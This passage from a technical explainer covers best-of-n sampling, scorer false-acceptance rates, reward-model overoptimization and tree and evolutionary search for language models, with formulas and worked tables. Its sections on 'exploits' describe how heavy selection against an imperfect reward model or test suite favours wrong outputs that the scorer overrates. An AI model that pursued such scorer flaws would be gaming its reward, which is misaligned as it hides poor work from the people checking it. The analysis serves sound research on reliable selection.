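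*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also gives an example with three possible outputs where ordinary best-of-n is not close to optimal. The outputs have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, respectively. Until n reaches about 50, best-of-n earns noticeably less reward than the optimal policy with the same divergence from the base distribution. This is consistent with *BoNBoN Alignment*, which considers a continuous range of outputs and measures win rate rather than reward.

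In long texts, ordinary best-of-n and the tilt become similar even for average reward. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that the best of e^Δ draws gets almost the same reward as the optimal policy with a divergence of Δ, and conclude that the two distributions must be close. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that a text's reward is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. In their example, with ten-token texts and a three-token vocabulary, the best of three draws has nearly the same average mix of tokens as the tilted distribution.

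In real models, each token depends on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring contexts. If the number of draws is e^(mδ) for m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, the divergence per token between the best-of-n and tilted distributions goes to zero as texts get longer. For a single step, the two distributions are identical only if the reward is a constant plus β(n − 1) ln u, in which case the tilt multiplies each probability by an amount proportional to u^(n−1), as best-of-n does.

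A sum of local scores can represent a penalty for repetition or a preference for certain words, but it cannot in general represent whether a proof is valid, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof even if the other steps are correct. The equivalence therefore does not cover many of the target classes for which people draw large numbers of samples.

Even where the assumptions hold, two distributions that differ little per token can give rare outputs very different probabilities. In the toy model, suppose best-of-n selects the text with the most unusual words from 4.4 billion draws. The matching tilted distribution is the writer who uses unusual words 20% of the time, or 100 per text on average. The winning draw has about 97 on average, and the two distributions diverge by only about 0.003 nats per word. But 95% of winners have between 95 and 100 unusual words, while texts from the tilted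 distribution vary much more. About 3% of them have at least 118, compared with about 1 in 230 million best-of-n winners. Such winners are so rare because the base distribution gives these texts a probability of about 10^−18, and selecting from 4.4 billion draws can multiply that by at most 4.4 billion.

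## How scorer errors determine which rare outputs are selected

Suppose that each draw has a probability p of one in a million of correctly answering a hard problem, and that the scorer accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. As with the lucky guesses on AIME questions, the accepted answers are then mostly wrong. Only about one in a thousand is correct, so a user who takes the first accepted answer will almost certainly get a wrong one.

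### Why the false acceptance rate must be well below p

The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong outputs that a scorer passes as right. If the scorer also passes a share a of the correct outputs, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

When p is small and a is close to 1, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is about p/(p + f). Half are correct when f equals p, and 99% are correct when f is about a hundredth of p. This share doesn't depend on the number of draws, so extra draws produce more accepted outputs, but the same proportion of them are wrong.

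| False acceptance rate | Share correct if p = 10^−2 | If p = 10^−4 | If p = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10^−5 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 10^−6 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 10^−8 | >99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

A scorer that works well for common answers can therefore be useless for rare ones. It is also hard to show that a scorer is good enough. By the rule of three, to show that f is below one in a million, we would need to test the scorer on about three million outputs known to be wrong and find that it rejects them all.

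Rejecting correct outputs does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A scorer that never passes a wrong output but rejects 90% of the correct ones only makes the search ten times longer. If the scorer does pass some wrong outputs, the rate at which it passes them, f, must also be ten times lower to keep the same share of accepted outputs correct.

A weak scorer can still be useful as a filter before a better check. In the opening example, a reviewer who takes ten minutes per answer would need about 170 hours to find each correct one with the filter, and about 19 years of continuous reading without it. Two automatic scorers with false acceptance rates of one in a thousand would both pass only one wrong answer in a million if their errors were independent. Often the errors are not independent. For example, two test suites that both omit the empty list will both pass a program that fails only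 on that input.

### What test suites let through

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these errors on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model and used the benchmark's own tests as the scorer. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

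For Llama 3.1 8B, the original tests accepted 25% of wrong programs. At that rate, if only one program in a million were correct, only one accepted program in 250,000 would be correct. The HumanEval tasks were much easier than that. The model's programs were correct 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the rest. The following table shows results calculated from these figures for software that keeps drawing programs until one passes or the attempts run out.

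| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The third attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones, because most of the tasks still unsolved by then are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. In Stroebl and colleagues' own experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. When the harm was high enough relative to the benefit, it was best not to use the model at all.

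The last row shows the highest accuracy this model can reach, however many programs it writes. A stronger model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first attempt will beat it. Weaker models had lower limits because more of their accepted programs were wrong. Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. The same errors can enter a new model's training data when developers use accepted outputs as examples.

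### Why more draws help and then hurt

A *reward model* is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. It scores each answer, and its most damaging errors under best-of-n are those at the very top of the ranking.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are good and 1 in 100,000 are *exploits*, worthless outputs with some feature that the reward model overrates. The reward model ranks exploits first, good outputs next and ordinary outputs last.

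| Draws | Ordinary output wins | Good output wins | Exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | <0.001% | 90% | 10% |
| 100,000 | <0.001% | 37% | 63% |
| 1 million | <0.001% | 0.005% | >99.9% |

Results improve up to about 700 draws and then get worse. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no exploits.

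Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected outputs with those, and scored the winners with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

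R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline can be slow. If the gain peaked at 1,000 draws, it would return to zero at about 50 billion by this formula, far beyond what Gao and colleagues tested. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

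Normally distributed random error does not explain the decline on its own. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of any increase in score is a real increase in quality. Drawing more outputs therefore still raises expected quality, but by less than the score rises. Gao and colleagues point out that a decline requires another kind of error, such as noise with heavier tails or features that stop indicating quality in extreme cases.

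Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and s is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection cannot raise the limit. Since K is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful number of draws grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, sM. Doubling the highest possible gain from 1,000 relevant comparisons would take about 8 trillion.

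The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, whereas a real reward model generalises from its training data. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

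Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, cite Stroebl and colleagues' work among the evidence that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, and analyse when this happens. They compare the selected output with that of a better policy. Their *coverage coefficient*, C, is the better policy's probability for an output divided by the base model's probability for it, averaged over the better policy's outputs. A low C is good, and C is a different quantity from pass@k. If the better policy returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, C is 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly. If the base model answers correctly one time in a million, C is a million.

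They measure the scorer's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true reward on draws from the base distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward lost by best-of-n compared with the better policy is at most

C/n + √(nε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because the draws become more likely to include an output as good as the better policy's. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times more likely, including outputs with inaccurate scores. The average squared error on selected outputs can therefore be up to n times the average on ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows in proportion to √n.

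With the best choice of n, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about (Cε²)^(1/3). In the worst case, no method that only samples and scores outputs can get the loss below √(Cε²)/4. For a pass-or-fail scorer that accepts every correct answer, ε² is about f and C is 1/p, so this lower limit becomes √(f/p)/4. The limit is below 10% only if f is less than about 0.16p, which is another form of the false acceptance rule.

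InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n selection, multiplies each output's base probability by (score − t)/β, or by zero if the score is below t. The setting β controls how cautious the selection is. The algorithm first draws a batch of outputs to estimate the t that makes the new probabilities sum to one. It then accepts or rejects outputs at random, with the chance of acceptance proportional to the multiplier, and returns the first one accepted.

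In the example with exploits, suppose ordinary outputs score 0, good ones 0.9 and exploits 1. With β at 0.005, t is about 0.4. Good outputs become 100 times more likely and exploits 120 times more likely, so the method returns a good output 99.9% of the time and an exploit 0.12% of the time. More draws bring the result closer to these figures, whereas best-of-n returns an exploit 63% of the time at 100,000 draws. But β has to be chosen to fit the problem. With β at 0.1, the method returns a good output only 10% of the time, and with β at one millionth, it returns only exploits.

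Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and enough draws, the loss is within a constant factor of the √(Cε²) limit. For any fixed β, the guaranteed performance does not fall as the number of draws increases. Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

Pessimistic selection helped most with a poor scorer. On GSM8K with 8,192 draws, best-of-n using the smallest of four reward models was 5.6% less accurate than the unselected model, while pessimistic selection was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, accuracy rose 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for pessimistic selection. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n at 8,192.

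### Average reward and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by changing how they judge both the method and the scorer. They judge a method by its win rate in true quality against a fresh draw, counting ties as half, and a scorer by how often it picks the wrong winner between two random draws. They argue that this scorer measure is closer to how developers train reward models. They also argue that squared error is a poor fit for best-of-n, because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not the selected output.

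Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor. It still degrades when n is too large, so the two papers agree about exploits. They also agree about pass-or-fail tasks, because average reward and win rate are equivalent there up to a constant factor.

Win rate and average reward differ mainly in how much they are affected by errors on rare outputs with very high rewards. An output at the 99th percentile beats a fresh draw 99% of the time, and the best output in a million beats one 99.99995% of the time. Selecting the first instead of the second lowers win rate by only about one percentage point, even if the second is a major discovery and the first is merely competent, but it could lose nearly all of the average reward. Huang and colleagues' proofs that best-of-n falls short depend on such cases, which barely affect win rate. Win rate suits someone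 choosing a better chatbot reply, but average reward is more relevant for someone looking for one exceptional output.

To stop the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top 1/M of the draws instead of taking the highest-scoring one. This is a form of *quantilizer*, a rule that chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. In the example with exploits, choosing from the top 1% gives a good output 99.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. More draws make the cutoff more accurate without favouring exploits further, but the guarantee still requires a suitable M.

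### Lowering the scores of atypical outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative, because it holds back unusual outputs even when the scorer is unlikely to misjudge them. They adjust each output's score instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar outputs, so they use its error to measure how atypical an output is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and choose the output with the highest result.

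They trained the network on responses to GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks, mostly not mathematical). The table shows the highest accuracy reached with up to 512 draws, then the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
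| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. On BigBench-Hard, 98% of the reward model's choices from 512 draws were wrong, which was worse than choosing with no guide.

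In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required marker before its final number, so part of the improvement may come from favouring the right format, which is common among typical responses.

These benchmarks also suit the method because their correct answers usually look ordinary. Suppose a model writes a correct but highly original proof that scores three standard deviations above average on the reward model and five above average on the measure of atypicality. With a penalty weight of 0.8, its adjusted score is 3 − 4, or −1, and it loses to a routine answer that scores 1 with no penalty. An exploit with the same two measurements would get the same adjusted score as the proof at any penalty weight, so the method cannot distinguish them.

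Choosing from the top 1/M of outputs involves a similar trade-off, because it multiplies any output's probability by at most M. If M is 100, a one-in-a-million solution can appear at most 0.01% of the time. Making it likely requires an M close to a million, but then the 1-in-100,000 exploits fill the whole top fraction if the scorer ranks them above the solution. Cautious selection therefore works well when good outputs are fairly common and exploits are rare, but if good outputs are as rare as exploits, only a more accurate scorer can help.

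### How kinds of scorer fail

The false acceptance rate depends on the outputs as well as the scorer, so no kind of scorer has a single rate. Only the test-suite figure in this table is a measured rate, and the other entries give other kinds of evidence of failure.

| Scorer | What wrongly passes or wins | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A valid proof of a statement that does not mean what the user intended | Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false acceptances |
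| Test suite | A program that fails only on untested inputs | 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong HumanEval programs passed |
| Reward model | A long or polished answer that is wrong | Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7% at 512 draws |
| Human judge | A familiar or convincing answer with an error the judge misses | Raters tended to prefer the more probable of two equally correct answers |
| The model itself | An error that the model makes often or fails to recognise | Majority voting can do worse on hard tasks |

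A proof checker is the best scorer for very rare outputs, because invalid proofs do not accumulate among the accepted outputs as more are drawn. The remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement omits a condition, in which case the easiest valid proof may rely on the omission and prove nothing of interest. More draws make such a proof easier to find, but a reader can look for the omission in the statement without checking every proof.

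Human judges can notice faults that no test was written to catch, but they can review only a few candidates, and a preference for familiar answers makes them less likely to select rare good ones. A model acting as the judge can review far more candidates. Stroebl and colleagues class both model judges and test suites as imperfect, because both can pass wrong answers.

Majority voting can also be used to select the final answer that appears most often among a model's draws. If a wrong answer appears in 40% of draws and the correct one in 1%, taking more draws makes the vote more certain to return the wrong answer.

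## How stepwise tree search reaches very improbable sequences

Best-of-n selection chooses once among finished outputs, so it can make any given output at most n times as likely. *Stepwise search* scores partial outputs and extends only the best, so it selects many times within one output, and the effects on the output's probability multiply.

### Twenty unlikely steps

Suppose a proof takes twenty steps, and the model writes each step correctly with probability 0.1, provided the earlier steps are right. It then writes the whole proof correctly with probability 0.1^20, or 10^−20. Sampling complete proofs until one is correct would take about 10^20 draws on average, or about 3,000 years at a billion draws a second.

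Suppose a scorer identifies wrong steps without error. The software draws one step, discards it if wrong, and draws again from the same place. Each right step takes ten draws on average, so the proof takes about 200 step draws, which is as much text as ten complete proofs. About 95% of runs finish within 275 step draws.

The proof is as improbable under the base distribution as before. The search reaches it because the scorer supplies ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of information at every step. Over twenty steps this adds up to 46.1 nats, the surprisal of the complete proof.

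### How step errors compound

Real scorers pass some wrong steps. If a scorer accepts every right step and a share f of the wrong ones, the first step it accepts is right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that one drawn step is right. If one wrong step ruins the proof and the search never goes back, a proof of B steps succeeds with probability

(p / (p + (1 − p)f))^B.

The table gives this probability for p = 0.1.

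| Wrong steps accepted | One step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 84% | 41% |
| 1% | 92% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 53% | 3 in a million | 10^−28 |

A search whose scorer catches 99% of wrong steps therefore produces a correct twenty-step proof less than one time in five. An even chance of success requires f to be at most about 0.4% with twenty steps and 0.08% with a hundred. Still, even a chance of 3 in a million is more than 10^14 times the chance without search.

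### What backtracking and parallel branches recover

An early mistake often shows up later as a long run of rejections, because no step that follows it works. Suppose that every continuation of a wrong step is also wrong. With f at 1%, the scorer then accepts 10.9% of the steps that follow a correct partial proof, but only 1% of those that follow a mistaken one.

A search can use this sign to backtrack. In the second row of the table below, the software removes the last accepted step whenever 50 draws in a row fail. This almost never removes a correct step, because 50 straight rejections happen only 0.3% of the time after a correct partial proof, compared with 61% after a mistaken one. In the third row, the software keeps ten partial proofs at once, draws 20 continuations of each, and keeps a random ten of those that pass. In the fourth, it has a perfect check for complete proofs and restarts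 the whole search until a proof passes.

| Method, with 1% of wrong steps accepted | Chance that the result is right | Average step draws |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 18% | 1,100 |
| Backtracking after 50 rejections | 85% | 460 |
| Ten parallel branches | 91% | 4,000 |
| Restarting until a final check passes | 100% | 6,100 |

Backtracking takes fewer draws here than continuing after a mistake, which requires about 100 draws for every further step. Searching parallel branches takes more draws but stops errors from compounding. Correct branches have about ten times as many acceptable successors as mistaken ones, so they displace the mistaken ones at every step. Mistakes in the last step remain because no later step exposes them.

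With f at 10%, the two acceptance rates are 19% and 10%, which are hard to tell apart. A limit of 20 rejections would remove 1.5% of correct steps but catch a mistake only 12% of the time. Restarting until a final check passes would take about 70 million step draws. A search with 1,000 parallel branches would take only 400,000 and end with about 50 correct proofs among the 1,000, although it would still need the final check to find them.

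These gains depend on the scorer accepting fewer steps after a mistake than after a correct partial proof. If it accepts equally many, the search has no signal for when to backtrack, and correct branches do not displace incorrect ones. The share of correct proofs then falls back to 18% or 3 in a million.

### The blockwise bound

Many systems pick the best of a fixed number of candidates at each stage instead of sampling until one passes. Suppose the software divides an output into B blocks, draws K candidates for each block, and keeps the highest-scoring one before moving to the next block.

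Because the probabilities of successive blocks multiply, the logarithm of the whole output's new probability divided by its old one is the sum of the log-ratios for the blocks. Each block is an ordinary best-of-K selection, so its log-ratio averages at most ln K − (K − 1)/K. Adding up the blocks gives

KL ≤ B(ln K − (K − 1)/K).

Beirami and colleagues prove this bound for outputs of varying length, with the average number of blocks in place of B. Also, no block becomes more than K times as likely, so no complete output becomes more than K^B times as likely.

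The table compares two ways of spending the same number of tokens on a twenty-block output. Its last column applies them to the twenty-step proof with a perfect scorer.

| Selection | Blocks drawn | Scorer calls | Largest KL divergence | Largest increase in probability | Chance of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 whole outputs | 320 | 16 | 1.8 nats | 16 times | At most 1.6 × 10^−19 |
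| Best of 16 at each block | 320 | 320 | 36.7 nats | About 10^24 times | 1.7% |

Blockwise selection usually fails here because, at each of the twenty steps, there is a 19% chance that none of the 16 draws is right. With 33 draws per step, or 660 in total, the chance of a correct proof exceeds one half.

A cap of 10^24 is too high to limit risk. If a million clean draws put an unwanted output's probability below 3 in a million, multiplying that bound by 10^24 still gives a number far above one. Unlike with best-of-n on whole outputs, clean tests of the unselected model therefore put no limit on what a blockwise search might produce. However, an output comes near the cap only if the scorer favours it at almost every block.

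### When rewards add up over a long output

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how the advantage of stepwise selection grows with length. In its example, each of a text's m symbols has a reward between 0 and 1, and the text's reward is the average of these. In a long text, high and low symbol rewards largely cancel out, so nearly every draw has about the same reward. Finding a complete text whose reward is ε above average takes at least on the order of e^(2mε²) draws.

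Selecting each symbol separately takes far fewer draws than selecting among whole texts. Suppose each symbol has a reward of 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. The best of n draws for a symbol has a reward of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^n, whatever the length of the text. If μ is one half, two draws per symbol raise the average reward from 50% to 75%. Selecting among whole texts takes more than 100,000 draws to have an even chance of finding a 100-symbol text with an average reward of at least 75%, and more than 10^26 draws for a 500-symbol text.

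The difference comes entirely from the sampling. If the software could calculate the ideal tilted distribution exactly, tilting each symbol or the whole text would give the same result. The paper finds that soft best-of-n on whole texts also needs a number of draws that grows exponentially with text length to approach that distribution.

The result assumes that the model draws every symbol independently from the same distribution and that the rewards add up. The paper acknowledges that neither is true of language models. Under these assumptions, an early choice cannot lower later rewards, which removes the main risk of committing to a step early. The paper also notes that scoring every symbol can take too much compute when the scorer is a large model.

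### Controlled decoding

A scorer for partial text has to predict how the finished text will turn out. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a *prefix scorer* to estimate the average reward a partial answer would earn if the original model completed it. One training method generates complete answers and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from every earlier point. Another sets the target at each point to the scorer's own average prediction one token later, and uses the real reward only at the end.

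The prefix scorer guides generation in two ways. In tokenwise control, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by e^(λV), where V is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength, then rescales and samples, so every token stays possible. In blockwise control, it draws K continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, discards the others, and repeats until the answer ends. Neither method changes the original model's weights.

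*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) extends the blockwise method to several goals, such as helpfulness and safety, each with its own scorer. At every block, the software looks for the weighting of the goals under which the candidates do worst, and keeps the candidate with the highest score under that weighting. This stops the search from improving on one goal by sharply worsening another. Longer blocks need fewer rounds of scoring. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds with one-token blocks and 20 with 25-token blocks. If the block is the whole answer, the method becomes a form of best-of-K.

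### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, called the beam width. At each stage, it extends every partial output in several ways, scores all the extensions together and keeps the best few. The ten-branch search above is a beam search with a pass-or-fail scorer, and blockwise best-of-K is a beam search with a width of one.

A wider beam helps keep a good step that the scorer slightly underrates, because the step only has to rank among the best few. But near-copies of one promising start can fill the whole beam, and the search cannot recover a branch it has dropped. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a less strict variant that keeps n partial texts, called particles. At each step it picks n of them at random, allowing repeats and favoring those with better scores, so a low-scoring text still has some chance of surviving.

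The kind of text that tree search finds depends on what the scorer measures. Many text-generation programs run beam search with the model's own probability as the score. This finds more typical text, as GPT-3's "best_of" option did.

### Depth-first and Levin tree search

Depth-first search extends the most promising step, then the most promising step after that, and goes back only when it reaches a dead end. It finishes answers quickly but can use its whole search budget on continuations of a poor first step.

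*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) adapts Levin tree search to language models. The search scores each partial output by dividing its number of steps by its probability under the model, and always extends the one with the lowest score. Suppose the first step is A with probability 0.51 or B with probability 0.49, and every later step offers two equally likely options. A scores 1.96 and B scores 2.04, so the search extends A first. A's two continuations score 7.8 each, so the search extends B next. A depth-first search would explore everything below A before trying B.

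Pendurkar and Sharon prove that Levin tree search reaches a finished output after extending at most g/π partial ones, where g is the number of steps in the finished output and π is its probability. If there are several finished outputs, the smallest value of g/π applies. For the twenty-step proof, g/π is 20/10^−20, or 2 × 10^21, so the guarantee is no better than sampling whole proofs. This is expected because the method works without a separate scorer, and the model's own probabilities can order the search but contain no information about which of the improbable steps is right.

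### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a partial output by trying it out. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from the beginning, the software follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches a partial output that it has not fully explored.
2. It adds one or more new steps there.
3. It completes the output, often by letting the model write the rest at random, and scores the result. Some versions score the partial output directly instead.
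4. It adds the score to the running average of every branch it passed through.

A common rule for choosing a branch at a fork adds a bonus of c√(ln N / n) to each branch's average score, where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch and c is a constant. If branch A has averaged 0.6 over 90 visits and branch B has averaged 0.4 over ten, then with c = 1, A's total is 0.83 and B's is 1.08, so the software tries B next. B's bonus shrinks as its visits increase, and the software returns to A unless B's average has improved.

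The software never permanently drops a branch under this rule, so it can correct an early misjudgement. However, the method needs many trials. Pendurkar and Sharon were studying small budgets, so they left it out of their experiments.

### Comparisons with whole-output selection

Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise control with best-of-n on three goals, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the goal was longer answers, choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same length and estimated divergence as choosing the best of 50 whole answers, while generating roughly one-eighth as much text. This is consistent with the blockwise bound, which allows up to 2.9 nats of divergence for three blocks with six candidates each, the same as for best-of-50.

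On the other two goals, helpful and harmless conversation and good summaries, blockwise control did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. A likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model for complete answers. On held-out pairs of answers, they agreed with people's preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Length is also an unusually easy goal, because it builds up block by block and the software can measure it at every stage, whereas a summary can start well and still leave out the main point.

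Those comparisons match the methods on divergence, not on compute. Mudgal and colleagues also ran two tests that gave both methods the same number of candidates. In the length test, blockwise control of the original model beat best-of-n on a preference-trained model, whether the methods used 4, 8 or 16 candidates. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, both methods used four candidates from a preference-trained model and did about equally well. The researchers also found that shorter blocks generally gave worse results for a given divergence, which suggests that the scorer judged short fragments poorly.

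*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a case close to the twenty-step example. Its system, Genesys, designs new kinds of language model and writes their code. Each design must pass tests of syntax, training behaviour and other requirements. If a complete program passes with probability p, retrying complete programs takes 1/p attempts on average, so Genesys writes one unit at a time and keeps each unit fixed once it passes. If a unit fails, Genesys goes back to the last working version and tries again.

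Cheng and colleagues tested versions of the system on 100 proposals.

| Version | Valid programs | Average token cost | Lines of code in functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 15.0 | 181 |
| Without unit-by-unit writing | 73% | 7.9 | 75 |
| Without the automatic code checker | 30% | 2.9 | 167 |

Removing the checker hurt results far more than removing the unit-by-unit method, as expected when errors compound across steps. The gain from writing in units is harder to judge because it took nearly twice as much computation. With about the same computation, running the version without units twice would give at least one valid program 93% of the time if failures were independent, but they probably are not, since some proposals are harder than others. The version without units also tended to write short, trivial programs, so the clearest advantage of the unit-by-unit method was in producing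 complicated code that worked.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared search methods with each other, not with best-of-n. They used models with one to eight billion parameters and counted each request to score a step as an extra unit of computation. Llama 3.1 8B solved 70% of logical deduction problems with Levin tree search and 49% with depth-first search. Beam search with a width of three did about as well as Levin tree search on block-stacking puzzles that take two moves. It did poorly on four-move puzzles within the same computation budgets, because extending three partial plans at every stage used them up.

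Longer plans were hard for every method. With Levin tree search, the same 8B model solved 33% of two-move puzzles, 18% of six-move ones and 6.5% of twelve-move ones. The search stopped at the first complete plan, even if it was wrong, so a larger budget could not correct the error.

### Stretches without a useful partial score

Stepwise search reduces the number of samples needed only when partial scores favour the right path. In some block-stacking puzzles, for example, the software must take apart a nearly finished tower to free a block at the bottom. If the scorer counts the blocks in their final places, each of these moves lowers the plan's score, which recovers only near the end.

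Selection then makes the solution less likely to be found. Suppose a right step has a probability of 0.1 but scores below every wrong one. Best-of-16 keeps it only if all 16 draws are right, which has a probability of 10^−16, compared with 0.1 without selection. A beam of ten with 20 draws per branch does no better, because about 180 of the 200 draws are wrong steps that outscore the right one, and only ten are kept. Backtracking reaches the right step only after the higher-scoring branches have failed, and Monte Carlo tree search reaches it only as its bonus for rarely visited branches grows.

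Trying complete continuations does not solve the problem if success is rare. In the twenty-step proof, a correct partial proof with three steps left leads to a correct ending once in 1,000 random completions. With ten steps left, it does so once in ten billion. A thousand trials from each early position would almost certainly all fail, so the results would not distinguish a right first step from a wrong one. A prefix scorer trained on the model's own completions has the same difficulty, since its training data would contain no successes.

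The remaining option is to judge the whole stretch at once. The table shows the average compute needed for the twenty-step proof if the scorer is perfect outside one stretch and can judge that stretch only once it is finished.

| Steps the scorer must judge together | Average step draws for the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 3 | 3,170 |
| 5 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10^11 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^21 |

Beyond three steps, each extra step in the stretch multiplies the amount of text needed by more than ten. A stretch of five steps is feasible, but one of ten needs as much text as five billion complete proofs. If the scorer can judge only complete proofs, the search is the same as sampling whole proofs until one passes.

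## Evolutionary search with automatic evaluators

Evolutionary search scores finished candidates, whereas stepwise search needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text. Software runs each candidate program, measures how well it does, and shows the better programs to a language model as starting points for further attempts. The method began with FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2024), which found new constructions in combinatorics. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch used millions of samples from small models to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples from stronger models and can evolve hundreds of lines.

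### One turn of the loop

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to a problem about grids of ones and zeros. The aim is to fit in as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns crossing in nine ones. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The software picks a program from its population, favouring high scores.
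2. It puts the program into a prompt and asks a language model for a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, which outputs a main grid and a trial grid. A valid main grid earns one point for each one it contains. The points double if the total equals the best so far and quadruple if it beats the best. A main grid with a forbidden pattern scores −1. The trial grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for having fewer forbidden patterns than chance would predict.
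4. The new program joins the population with its score.

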